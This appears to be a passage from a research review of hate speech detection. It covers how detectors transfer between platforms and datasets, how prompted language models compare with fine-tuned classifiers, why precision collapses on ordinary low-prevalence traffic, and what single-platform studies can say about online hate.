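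Research on a related problem suggests that detectors can transfer well when labels are similar. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) tested how well detectors transfer between a YouTube dataset and one from three platforms. The study's coding scheme differed from the YouTube dataset's but was meant to capture similar concepts, and scores fell only slightly. The result is uncertain because the smaller dataset contains few violent posts.

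Differences in labels and selection can therefore lower a detector's score at least as much as differences between platforms, so a poor score on another platform's dataset is weak evidence of a platform effect. The platform may still matter, because the detector's failure on Xiaohongshu is too large to be due to chance. Razo and Kübler also found larger differences between sources than between sampling methods, although their sources had different labels too.

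The two explanations also overlap. Zhao and colleagues argue that a platform's moderation and its audience's tolerance affect both how people write and which posts count as hateful. If they are right, using a single labelling scheme removes some of the real difference between platforms along with the accidental differences between teams. A company that moderates by its own rules needs test labels based on those rules, but a researcher comparing hate across platforms needs one standard for all of them.

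### Whether prompted models avoid the problem

A prompted model is not fine-tuned on one platform before being tested on another, so there is no drop in its score to calculate. Its scores can still differ between platforms. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) compared such a model with BERT on the Davidson dataset, HateXplain and HatEval (the English part of Basile's dataset). They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other two. They prompted Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 with instructions and two labelled examples from a separate collection.

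| Test dataset | Platform | AUC of BERT trained on another dataset | AUC of prompted LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Twitter | 0.61–0.70 | 0.95 |
| HatEval | Twitter | 0.66–0.70 | 0.80 |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | 0.67–0.69 | 0.88 |

LLaMA-3 averaged 0.87 and BERT 0.67. LLaMA-3's scores differed most between the two Twitter datasets, so the platform does not explain the variation. The way the team prepared the Davidson data also inflated the score. They counted an offensive tweet as hateful if at least one labeller had called it hate speech. They removed the other offensive tweets, which left a fairly easy contrast between hateful tweets and harmless ones.

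A high AUC means that the model ranks posts well, but a moderator also has to choose the score above which to flag them. Among the posts on which LLaMA-3 was most confident, its label differed from the human one 35% of the time in HateXplain and 7% of the time in Davidson. Almost all of the HateXplain errors were false alarms. Anyone who moves a prompted model to a new platform therefore still needs labelled posts from that platform to set the threshold.

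Shubeli and colleagues made two other choices that may have helped LLaMA-3. They removed the HateXplain posts that most labellers had called merely offensive, and they averaged the model's probabilities over ten versions of the question. Model size also matters. A 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, averaged 0.87 on the same three datasets, while a 1-billion-parameter version averaged 0.65, slightly worse than BERT.

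A large model fine-tuned on many datasets can do better than the same model given only instructions, even on a dataset it has not seen. Edman and colleagues trained nine further versions of their model, each without the training data of one test dataset, and these generally did better on the omitted dataset than the prompted model. Each version was still trained on many other Twitter datasets, so the test shows transfer to new labels and selection methods more than to a new platform.

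*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) found that fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters beat prompted ones, including OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, in all 14 languages tested. The training and test posts in this comparison came from the same dataset, which favours fine-tuning.

Implicit hate remains difficult for both approaches. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), an instruction-tuned language model reached a macro-F1 of 0.64 in one cross-dataset test and 0.71 in another. Large embedding models did better, improving on earlier methods by about 1 point within a dataset and by up to 20 points across datasets.

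Prompting a capable model is therefore a better starting point than reusing a small detector trained on one other dataset. A model fine-tuned on posts from the new source, or on a wide range of datasets, usually does even better. These experiments used small or older models, so the difference may be smaller with newer ones.

### Whether models have already seen the test posts

Developers train language models on text from the public web, and many hate speech datasets are public. A model's training data may therefore include the test posts, and perhaps their labels. LLaMA-3's training data is unpublished, but OLMo's is public, so Shubeli and colleagues searched it for the test posts. They looked for each post's full text or, in longer posts, any run of 13 words. They found 56% of the Davidson test posts, 60% of HatEval's and 34% of HateXplain's.

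Seeing a post's text in training would help a model less than seeing the text with its label. Between 0.2% and 0.7% of the test posts also appeared in the data that OLMo's developers used to teach it to follow instructions, mostly in exercises that included the label. OLMo was not consistently more accurate on posts that appeared in its training data. But those posts differed from the rest in the type of text and the proportion that were hateful, so this comparison does not settle whether OLMo had memorised them.

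The team also tested the detectors on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities. They removed every test statement that matched OLMo's training data, which left 880 of 940. On these, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo reached an AUC of 0.87, the same as its average on the other datasets, while BERT detectors trained on the older datasets averaged 0.63. Having seen the test statements during training is therefore unlikely to explain most of OLMo's advantage. But ToxiGen's statements do not come from a platform, and text written by one language model may be easier for another to classify.

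For models with secret training data, a stronger test would use posts written after the developers finished collecting text. This excludes the benchmarks researchers most often use to compare detectors, including all three in the table above.

### Training methods that reduce the loss

The simplest remedy is to pool labelled posts from several datasets. Shubeli and colleagues compared pooling with other methods on the same six combinations of training and test datasets. In the table, "new posts" are posts from the test dataset, excluding those used to test the detector.

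| How they trained BERT | Human labels for new posts | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| On one other dataset | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same, then on its own confident labels for new posts | 0 | 0.65 |
| As three models that label new posts for one another | 0 | 0.70 |
| First to predict missing words in new posts, then on one other dataset | 0 | 0.71 |
| On both other datasets together | 0 | 0.73 |
| On one other dataset, then on LLaMA-3's confident labels for new posts | 0 | 0.86 |
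| On one other dataset, then on random new posts with human labels | 2,000 | 0.89 |
| The same, with LLaMA-3's labels as well | 2,000 | 0.90 |

Pooling the datasets raised the average by 6 points. A pool cut to the size of the largest single dataset still raised it by 5, so most of the gain came from having more varied data rather than more of it.

More varied training data does not always improve a detector. When Bokaei and colleagues merged their data from 14 languages, macro-F1 rose by 2 points for English and 5 for Spanish but fell by 16 for Persian and Malay. When they merged only languages that had transferred well to each other, the scores matched or beat the single-language results in every case, by up to 6 points. They chose these groups using their own transfer tests, so the gains may be smaller on new data. Shahi and Majchrzak similarly recommend adding datasets from other platforms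 that have similar definitions and content.

Teams can also pool artificial posts. In *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020) generated a million artificial posts from five datasets, four of them from Twitter. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.71 on HateXplain for a detector trained on synthetic data.

Another family of methods tries to stop a detector from relying on signs of the platform. During training, a second program tries to guess from the detector's internal representation of a post where the post came from. The detector learns to label hate correctly while making that guess harder, which amounts to minimising

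loss = *L*(hate) − λ *L*(platform)

where each *L* measures the errors in one task and λ sets how strongly to hide the platform. This can discourage the detector from treating a Twitter convention as a sign of hate. It can also remove useful information. If most Gab posts in the training data are hateful and most tweets are not, many signs of hate are also signs of Gab. Hiding the platform does nothing about labellers who applied different definitions, either.

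Causal methods start from a theory of which features make a post hateful and which only accompany hate on a given platform. PEACE, an earlier framework by some members of Zhao's team, relied on two cues that should mean the same on every platform, sentiment and aggression. Zhao and colleagues warn that such hand-picked cues can miss subtle hate.

The paper's own method, CADET, divides the representation of a post into the writer's motivation, the target, the style and the platform context, and predicts hate from the motivation part alone. During training it also switches the style between explicit and implicit and penalises the detector if its answer changes. When trained on one style of hate and tested on the other, CADET reached an average macro-F1 of 0.81, a relative improvement of 13% over the best competing method, which puts that method at about 0.72. This result is relevant to platforms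 where users disguise their insults, but it does not measure transfer between platforms.

All these methods are meant to work without human labels from the new platform, but even a few hundred such labels can help. In the experiments by Shubeli and colleagues, BERT averaged 0.77 with 200 human labels, and 0.87 when they added labels from LLaMA-3. With 2,000 human labels, adding LLaMA-3's labels raised the average by less than one point. At the 52 cents per tweet that Rahman's team paid, 200 human labels would cost about $100.

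Which posts people label can also matter. Ren, Zhao and Wang fine-tuned their Chinese detector on 320 comments that it had misclassified, and its average F1 over the four platforms rose from 0.44 to 0.54. With 320 random comments, the average fell to 0.37. The comparison leaves out the extra work the better method takes, since someone has to check many comments to find 320 errors. The gain in recall also brought more false alarms on Weibo, where precision fell from 0.59 to 0.47 in the team's main experiment.

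Training a detector only on new posts can make it worse at classifying the old ones. After the OLID detector was trained further on 500 English MLMA tweets, its macro-F1 on OLID fell from 0.80 to an average of 0.44 across three runs, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.69. Training on both datasets together lowered the OLID score by only 3 to 4 points. A team that wants one detector for several platforms should therefore include some of the original posts in every round of training.

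New labels also help only with posts similar to the labelled ones. With 2,000 labels from HatEval's training data, Shubeli and colleagues' best BERT detectors reached an AUC of about 0.87 on other tweets from that data. On HatEval's official test set, the same method reached only 0.66 to 0.68, while prompted LLaMA-3 reached 0.76. Both sets come from Twitter and the same project, but they differ in how often tweets with certain hashtags and terms are hateful.

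## Testing a detector on ordinary traffic

A detector can fail even on the platform that supplied its training data. Researchers oversample hateful posts because random samples cost too much to label, but a company or a social scientist usually wants to run the detector on everything people post. Hate is far rarer there than in the training data, and the harmless posts are different too.

### How rarity lowers precision

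Abusive posts make up 36.7% of the average dataset in the review by Vidgen and Derczynski, but probably under 1% of ordinary traffic. A short formula shows what this difference does to precision:

precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

Here *R* is recall, *p* is prevalence, and *F* is the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%. For every 100,000 posts, the results are:

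| Prevalence | Hateful posts | Hateful posts found | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.7% | 36,700 | 29,360 | 3,165 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.29% | 290 | 232 | 4,986 | 4% |

The last row uses an estimate for Twitter in September 2022. The detector is equally good at separating hateful posts from harmless ones in all three rows. To keep a precision of 90% when 1% of posts are hateful, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless posts, compared with one in 20 now.

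Vidgen and Derczynski point out that a program that flags everything has 70% precision and 100% recall on a dataset that is 70% hate speech. The same program would have only 1% precision on traffic that is 1% hate speech.

Recall and the false positive rate are both likely to change when the detector is used on ordinary traffic, although the formula treats them as constant. Every harmless tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a term from a hate speech list. Most ordinary tweets do not, so the detector should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless tweets there. Recall may also fall, because ordinary traffic includes hate speech that contains none of the listed terms. Measuring the combined effect requires a random sample of that traffic.

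### A random sample from one day of Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew its sample from an archive of all public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million in total. After removing retweets, it took 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries whose users tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria), for a total of 240,000.

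Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. The 36 labellers had first practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed closely enough. All three gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every tweet is neutral.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 0.2% in Kenya, 0.4% in English, 0.5% in the United States, 1.0% in German and 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

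These figures depend on the definition of hate speech. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling Green party supporters vermin, and these make up 66% of the hate in German. A follow-up study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used Twitter's own policy, which covers groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. It enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and found that an average of 0.29% were hateful across the eight languages. The narrower definition probably explains much of the difference from HateDay. Without political hate, HateDay's German figure would fall from 1.0% to about 0.3%.

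### How detectors scored on the sample

HateDay tested up to five of the most downloaded detectors for each language or country on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also tested Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity and related traits, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which were prompted without further training. For comparison, it ran the same detectors on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck's test sentences.

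The study measured average precision. To calculate it, one ranks all posts from highest to lowest score, notes the precision at each hateful post, and averages these values. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random one gives roughly the prevalence of hateful posts.

Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The table shows Perspective, which was the best detector in most of the samples, and Llama 3.1. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

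| Sample | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, HateDay | Llama 3.1, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19% | 10% ± 6 | 1% |
| English | 53% or 59% | 10% ± 4 | 5% |
| French | 40% | 38% ± 6 | 7% |
| German | 54% | 19% ± 4 | 6% |
| Indonesian | 66% | 11% ± 6 | 3% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 15% ± 7 | 2% |
| Spanish | 51% | 34% ± 6 | 7% |
| Turkish | 31% | 7% ± 4 | 3% |
| India | 62% | 43% ± 6 | 13% |
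| Kenya | 32% | 9% ± 6 | 2% |
| Nigeria | 44% | 9% ± 7 | 3% |
| United States | 53% or 59% | 12% ± 3 | 5% |

(The paper gives two different figures for Perspective on the English academic datasets, which also serve as the comparison for the United States. Perspective does not officially support Turkish.)

The detectors' scores are low but much better than chance. A random ranking of the English tweets would score about 0.4%, so Perspective's 10% is about 25 times better. Because average precision falls as hate becomes rarer, the drop from 40% to 9.4% overstates how much worse the detectors became at telling hate from other posts.

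The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Perspective scored 43% in India and 12% in the United States, but both figures are about 25 times the local prevalence. Tonneau and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap, that academic datasets on India cover the groups people there attack most, while English datasets neglect political hate. Across the 12 samples, detectors did better where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those in HateDay (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance was not significantly linked to the number of labelled posts available. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just 12 samples and their prevalences differ so much.

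The test also put Llama 3.1 at a disadvantage. The team asked it three times whether each tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score, so the 20,000 tweets could receive only four different scores. The prompt also did not define hate speech. In the 2026 follow-up, a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reached high recall only at very low precision. No setting of Perspective or the best open-source detectors gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

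### The same platform and the same labellers

The academic datasets in the HateDay comparison came from other teams with their own definitions, and some detectors may have been trained on those datasets. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, avoids both problems. The same four people labelled all of its tweets using the same guidelines. The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 tweets found with keywords and active learning, then tested them on held-back tweets from that collection and on 30,000 random tweets.

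The best detectors reached an average precision of about 83% on the held-back tweets and 34% on the random ones. A change of platform or definition can't explain this drop. On the random tweets, GPT-3.5 and Perspective scored 3% and 4%, and a detector trained on HateXplain, whose posts are mostly American, scored 0.6%. That detector gave high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

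Only 49 of the random tweets (0.16%) were hateful, and the team's own Nigerian model reached an F1 of at most about 0.40. If precision and recall were both 0.40, the detector would find about 20 of the 49 hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 30 of the other 29,950. That is about one false alarm per 1,000 non-hateful tweets, but most of the flags would be wrong.

How the team chose its training tweets also mattered. Of the hateful tweets found by active learning, 73% contained none of the search keywords, compared with 8% of those in the keyword-based sample. Detectors trained on the active learning sample did better on the random tweets than detectors trained on a keyword-based sample of the same size and with the same share of hate. Better selection of training data can therefore recover some of the lost performance without adding a platform.

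### Which tweets the detectors got wrong

Offensive tweets that did not attack a group were a major source of false alarms. They made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each HateDay sample, and outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking in the Arabic, English, Portuguese, US and Kenyan samples. Davidson's team described this confusion in 2017, but it causes more false alarms in ordinary traffic, where offensive tweets greatly outnumber hateful ones.

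Detectors also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate to criticise it, and to replies that might be hateful but made no sense without the conversation. Labellers saw only the text of each tweet, so some of these replies may have the wrong label.

To study the misses, Tonneau and colleagues looked at hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores. Among these tweets, political hate was over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples and gender-based hate in 7, while religious hate was under-represented in 10. Tweets that labellers had disagreed on were also more common among the misses, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as hate.

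### How many posts people would have to check

Since the detectors make too many mistakes to remove posts automatically, a platform could let people check the highest-scoring ones. The share of all posts they must check is

share to check = recall × prevalence / precision

In every HateDay sample, moderators using the best public detectors would have to check at least 10% of each day's tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. The workload ranges from 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya to 5.1 million for English. In English, where 0.4% of tweets are hateful, the formula gives a precision of at most about 3%, so moderators would read at least 30 harmless tweets for every hateful one. If they checked only 1% of tweets, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

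The 2026 follow-up reaches a more optimistic conclusion because it measures exposure to hate rather than the number of hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by a combination of hate score and early likes, replies and shares, so moderators would see the most popular hateful tweets first. They assumed that three people check each tweet, each working through 100 tweets an hour, and that moderators for English earn $20 an hour. Preventing 80% of engagement with English hate would then cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Doing the same for all eight languages would cost 7.9%.

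Checking 5.1 million English tweets a day at the same pay and speed would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or 22% of that revenue. The estimates use different definitions of hate, but they probably differ mainly because few tweets attract much engagement. The cheaper plan would leave many rarely seen hateful tweets online. The estimate also counts only engagement in the first ten minutes after posting, so it may undercount engagement with tweets that spread later.

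### What HateDay can and cannot show

HateDay removes selection bias within Twitter because it does not use keywords, topics or lists of users to select tweets for labelling. If a detector trained on tweets scores poorly on it, a change of platform cannot be the cause. But HateDay contains only tweets, so it cannot show whether a detector that works on ordinary tweets would also work on ordinary comments on YouTube, Facebook or other platforms. It also covers only one day, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and the topics would have been different on another day.

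Some samples contain very few hateful tweets. The paper reports 31 for Kenya and 430 for India (although its prevalence figure of 1.7% for India implies about 340). In the Kenyan sample, finding one more hateful tweet raises a detector's recall by about three percentage points. If a detector found half the hateful tweets in each sample, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would extend about 18 points either side for Kenya and about 5 for India. The Kenyan results are therefore too uncertain to rank detectors with similar scores.

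The labels cover only text, so a hateful picture with a harmless caption would count as neutral. The samples also depend on the accuracy of the tools that sorted tweets by language and country. The country samples are weaker because they rely on the locations users enter in their profiles, which identified a country for only about a quarter of users.

The archive captured tweets about ten minutes after posting, so Twitter may also have removed some hate before then. The follow-up suggests that this loss was small. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and a search of the archive for severe hate found explicit violations that were still up after ten minutes.

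### Random samples from other platforms

The closest equivalent from another mainstream platform comes from Bluesky, which publishes a live stream of all its posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes a collection of 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, about 1% of which had a label from the company's moderation service. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts from a collection of the same size and period according to Bluesky's rules, and found that 2.7% were unsafe.

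That figure is not comparable to HateDay's because it covers every kind of violation, including pornography and self-harm, and counts images as well as text. At HateDay's rate, 1,000 posts would contain about seven hateful ones, too few to test a hate speech detector.

The study is still useful because it tested recent models on both random posts and posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The models received the platform's full policy.

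| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The labellers judged 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.91, only 0.01 below the scores of 0.92. Bluesky's service necessarily gets 0.91, because it had flagged every post in the set.

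The published figures also show that both error rates change in ordinary traffic. Gemini 3.5 missed 3% of the unsafe posts in the moderated set but 33% in the random one. It wrongly flagged about two thirds of the safe posts in the moderated set but only about 1.5% in the random one. The safe posts in the moderated set were hard cases that Bluesky's service had already misclassified, while most random posts are plainly harmless. The random sample contains only 27 unsafe posts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the changes are large.

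The models flagged far too many random posts when given only the names and descriptions of the labels. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, reached an F1 of 0.14. Even when given the full policy, it scored lower than the general model it was based on, which reached 0.44.

Another study, *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), compared language models with Bluesky's own moderation decisions on text posts from August 2025. This spares researchers from labelling the posts themselves, but a model then appears wrong when it flags something the moderators missed. Moderators can miss many such posts. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that closely resembled moderated ones but had no moderation label, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe.

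Researchers have also labelled representative samples from Gab. But Tonneau and colleagues note that hate is easier to detect on such largely unmoderated sites because it is much more common there. None of these studies has a sample from YouTube, Facebook or Instagram comparable to HateDay's sample from Twitter.

### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy or borrow a detector instead of building one. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries. They balanced their test sets between hateful and harmless posts, so the precision they measured does not apply to ordinary traffic. The error rates they measured can still be used in the precision formula, as in the last two columns of this table.

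| Service | Harmless posts flagged, Civil Comments | Hate missed, Civil Comments | Hate missed, implicit hate | Precision at 50% hate | Precision at 1% hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 55% | 96% | 19% |
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 53% | 81% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 42% | 78% | 3% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 22% | 63% | 2% |

The precision columns use the Civil Comments error rates, and the implicit hate comes from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of posts that often express stereotypes without slurs. The calculation is only a rough guide. Random comments may include fewer harmless ones that a detector would mistake for hate, as on Bluesky. But the auditors used only Civil Comments posts on which every labeller had agreed, which makes the test easier than real moderation.

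Hartmann's team examined about 2,000 errors the services made on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% were posts that used an unusual or coded name for the group under attack. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" also led the services to overlook hate.

Many false alarms were harmless posts that merely mentioned a group. These made up 27% of the false alarms from Microsoft's service and 6% of those from Perspective. Others came from factual descriptions of discrimination, replies that argued against hate, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority. Substituting "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

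The auditors ran these tests in 2024, and companies can change their services without notice. Results also depend on the customer, because most services return a score and let the customer choose the threshold for action. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked posts fairly well (an AUC of 0.83) but missed 75% of the hate and flagged only 1% of the harmless posts, so its threshold was probably too high for that kind of text. A lower threshold would catch more hate, but if 1% of posts are hateful, flagging another 1% of the harmless posts adds about one false alarm for every hateful post in the traffic.

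## What studies of one platform can and cannot say about online hate

Social scientists use detectors to study questions such as how common online hate is, whom it targets and whether moderation reduces it. A perfect detector run on every tweet would answer these questions only for Twitter. To learn whether the answers hold elsewhere, researchers have to compare platforms.

Most papers that introduce datasets of hateful communication use a single platform, so their data cannot show how platforms differ. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, reviewed 341 such papers and found that 252 (74%) used only one. Reviews offer little comparison either. Matthes, Koban and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research*, examined 206 reviews and found that 21.8% gave information on platform differences, and only one made them a major topic. Most of the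 206 are about cyberbullying and only 19 are mainly about hate speech, so the 21.8% describes a wider field than hate speech research. *Far-right social media communication in the light of technology affordances*, a review covering five platforms, reports that most analyses of the far right look at one platform but generalise their findings.

### How common hate is

A random sample from one platform can give a good estimate for that platform. Tonneau and colleagues estimate from their 2022 samples that users posted 224,963 hateful tweets a day in eight languages, not counting retweets. Applying the average prevalence of 0.29% to some 200 million tweets would give about 587,000. That calculation includes retweets and gives every language equal weight, although English has far more tweets than most and a fairly low share of hate. A single overall rate therefore describes few users' experience,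 even within Twitter.

Comparing platforms is harder. For the British communications regulator Ofcom, Davey, Miller and Guhl (2023), in *Hate of the Nation*, searched five platforms for 334 words and phrases associated with hate during August 2022. They then ran 22 existing models on the results and combined their outputs to flag "plausibly hateful" messages, which have at least one reasonable hateful interpretation. (For Reddit, people made the final decision.)

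| Platform | Messages with a keyword | Plausibly hateful | Share | What the team could search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2,738,344 | 394,753 | 14% | Nearly all public tweets |
| 4chan | 32,902 | 26,085 | 79% | UK users' posts on one political board |
| Facebook | 339,857 | 1,540 | 0.5% | Posts, but not comments, mainly from large public pages and groups |
| Instagram | 22,392 | 162 | 0.7% | Posts, but not comments, from verified accounts and those with at least 50,000 followers |
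| Reddit | 6,829 | 141 | 2% | Posts, but not comments, with a limit on results per search |

Twitter has 256 times as many hateful messages as Facebook in this table, but the last column explains much of the gap. Correcting for false positives would make the gap slightly larger, because precision was 71% on Twitter and 63% on Facebook and Instagram. The percentages are no safer to compare than the counts, because the keywords have different harmless uses on each platform. On Facebook and Instagram, for example, the search returned many posts in Filipino, where one British slur means "please". Davey and colleagues warn against comparing the platforms and present the figures as minimums, subject to false positives.

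A newer study compares platforms using posts on the same subject. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) examines 2.86 million posts about the 2024 US election from TikTok, X and Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. A language model labelled six kinds of hostile rhetoric, such as presenting a group as a threat or blaming it for social problems. The share of posts containing each kind differed only slightly between platforms.

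That similarity may partly come from labelling errors. On 600 test items labelled by people, the model flagged 93% of the positive cases with a precision of 0.70, which implies that it also flagged about 31% of the negative ones. If 5% of posts on one platform and 10% on another actually presented a group as a threat, a model with those error rates would flag 34% and 37%, and the twofold difference would almost disappear. The false positive rate is probably lower on ordinary posts, because the researchers had used another model to find likely positives for the test. But errors that are equally common everywhere still make platforms look more alike. Only 67 of the 600 items came from Truth Social, too few to show whether the model's errors were equally common there.

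### Whom it targets, and in what words

The main targets of hate seem to vary less between platforms than the language does. In the random samples from Twitter, hate based on race, ethnicity or national origin was the most common kind, followed by gender. *Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023) found that racism was also by far the most common type in 1,150 hate communities on Facebook, Instagram, Gab, Telegram, 4chan and the Russian network VKontakte. It appeared in nearly 7 million of 59 million English posts. The two teams used different platforms and selection methods, so the prominence of racism is unlikely to be peculiar to Twitter.

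Davey's team also found similar target groups on all five platforms, though this is weaker evidence because they used the same keywords on each. They then read 350 flagged messages from each of 4chan, Facebook and Twitter, and every flagged message from Reddit and Instagram. 4chan users routinely used slurs, even for one another, and violent language was most common on 4chan and Reddit. Hate on Facebook was more likely to appear in long posts, and hate against Jews there relied more on conspiracy theories than on slurs. A detector or word list based on one of these styles could therefore undercount hate written in another, even if the targets are the same.

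Researchers comparing platforms also can't measure hate against a target they have no label for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 492 datasets and found race as a target in 38%, gender in 35% and religion in 32%, while age, body image and social class were rare. Lupu's seven types of hate don't include disability or age, so the study can't show how common attacks based on either are on any of its six platforms. Yu's team also searched 15 widely used datasets for words that indicate a target. Up to 16% of the posts with such a word concerned a kind of group that the dataset's makers had not included in their definition or procedures.

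Users may also disguise hate against some groups more on one platform than on another. Clausen and colleagues describe a Telegram study in which researchers had difficulty finding hate against gender minorities. The researchers suggested that these groups might be less visible in the channels they studied, or that users might attack them in coded language. These explanations have opposite implications for how much hate the groups face on Telegram, and counting posts with recognisable terms cannot show which is correct.

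### Who writes it

Badaan, Hoffarth and colleagues (2023), in *Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice*, compared the language of liberals and conservatives in about 730,000 tweets from 2016 that mentioned social groups. They estimated each user's politics from the political accounts that user followed, which was possible because Twitter made those connections public. Conservative users were more likely to express negative prejudice (a correlation of 0.21) and to use name-calling (0.15). For hateful language the correlation was only 0.011, so ideology explained about 0.01% of the variation.

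The researchers define their population as messages in the "U.S. Twittersphere", but draw conclusions about online prejudice. A study of two other platforms gives a reason to limit those conclusions to Twitter. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compares conservative discussion on Reddit and Truth Social and finds it more toxic on Reddit, even after accounting for differences between users. The gap varied by topic. On education and parental rights, the average toxicity score was 0.26 on Reddit and 0.23 on Truth Social.

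This shows that people in the same political camp can write differently on different platforms. A difference between liberals and conservatives on Twitter may therefore reflect who joins Twitter and how people behave there, as well as ideology. The result does not show that Reddit's conservatives are more hateful, because toxicity includes rudeness that attacks no group.

A study of one platform can correct mistakes about how many of its users write hate, without any comparison with other platforms. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, three accounts wrote more than half of the hateful tweets. Davey's team searched nearly all public English tweets for a month and traced the 394,753 they flagged to 273,645 accounts, an average of 1.4 tweets per account. Some of the flags are wrong, and a longer period would show more repeat offenders, but the extreme concentration in the older dataset clearly came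 from how its makers selected tweets and was not typical of Twitter.

### How it rises and spreads

Lupu's study of reactions to news events provides the clearest evidence that a finding can depend on the platform. The team searched for hate communities by hand and included any in which at least two of the 20 latest posts contained hate speech or supported fascist ideas. They followed these communities from June 2019 to December 2020.

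After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, racist posts across the whole sample rose to three and a half times their earlier level. On Facebook they rose tenfold within days and were still at five times the earlier level a month later. They changed little on VKontakte, perhaps because its users pay less attention to US politics. Researchers who studied only one of these platforms would therefore reach very different conclusions about the killing's effect on racist posts, depending on which one they chose.

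The pooled figure of 250% has a similar problem. More than half of the posts come from 4chan, so the overall trend largely follows 4chan's. 4chan had the largest rise in the number of hateful posts, while Facebook had the largest percentage rise, a measure that partly depends on how much hate there was to begin with. The sample included neither Twitter nor YouTube, so it is unclear which of these patterns they would have followed. It also contains only public communities that the researchers found. Lupu and colleagues therefore do not extend their results to all online hate or claim to have proved that the events caused the changes.

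Whether hateful posts attract more attention than others also depends on the platform. Davey's team compared messages flagged as hateful with other messages that contained one of the team's keywords. The table gives the average for hateful messages first, then for the others.

| Platform | Likes or score | Shares | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 7 / 10 | 1 / 1 | – |
| Reddit | 26 / 46 | – | 8 / 20 |
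| Facebook | 30 / 40 | 13 / 11 | 12 / 9 |
| Instagram | 1,157 / 937 | – | 77 / 30 |

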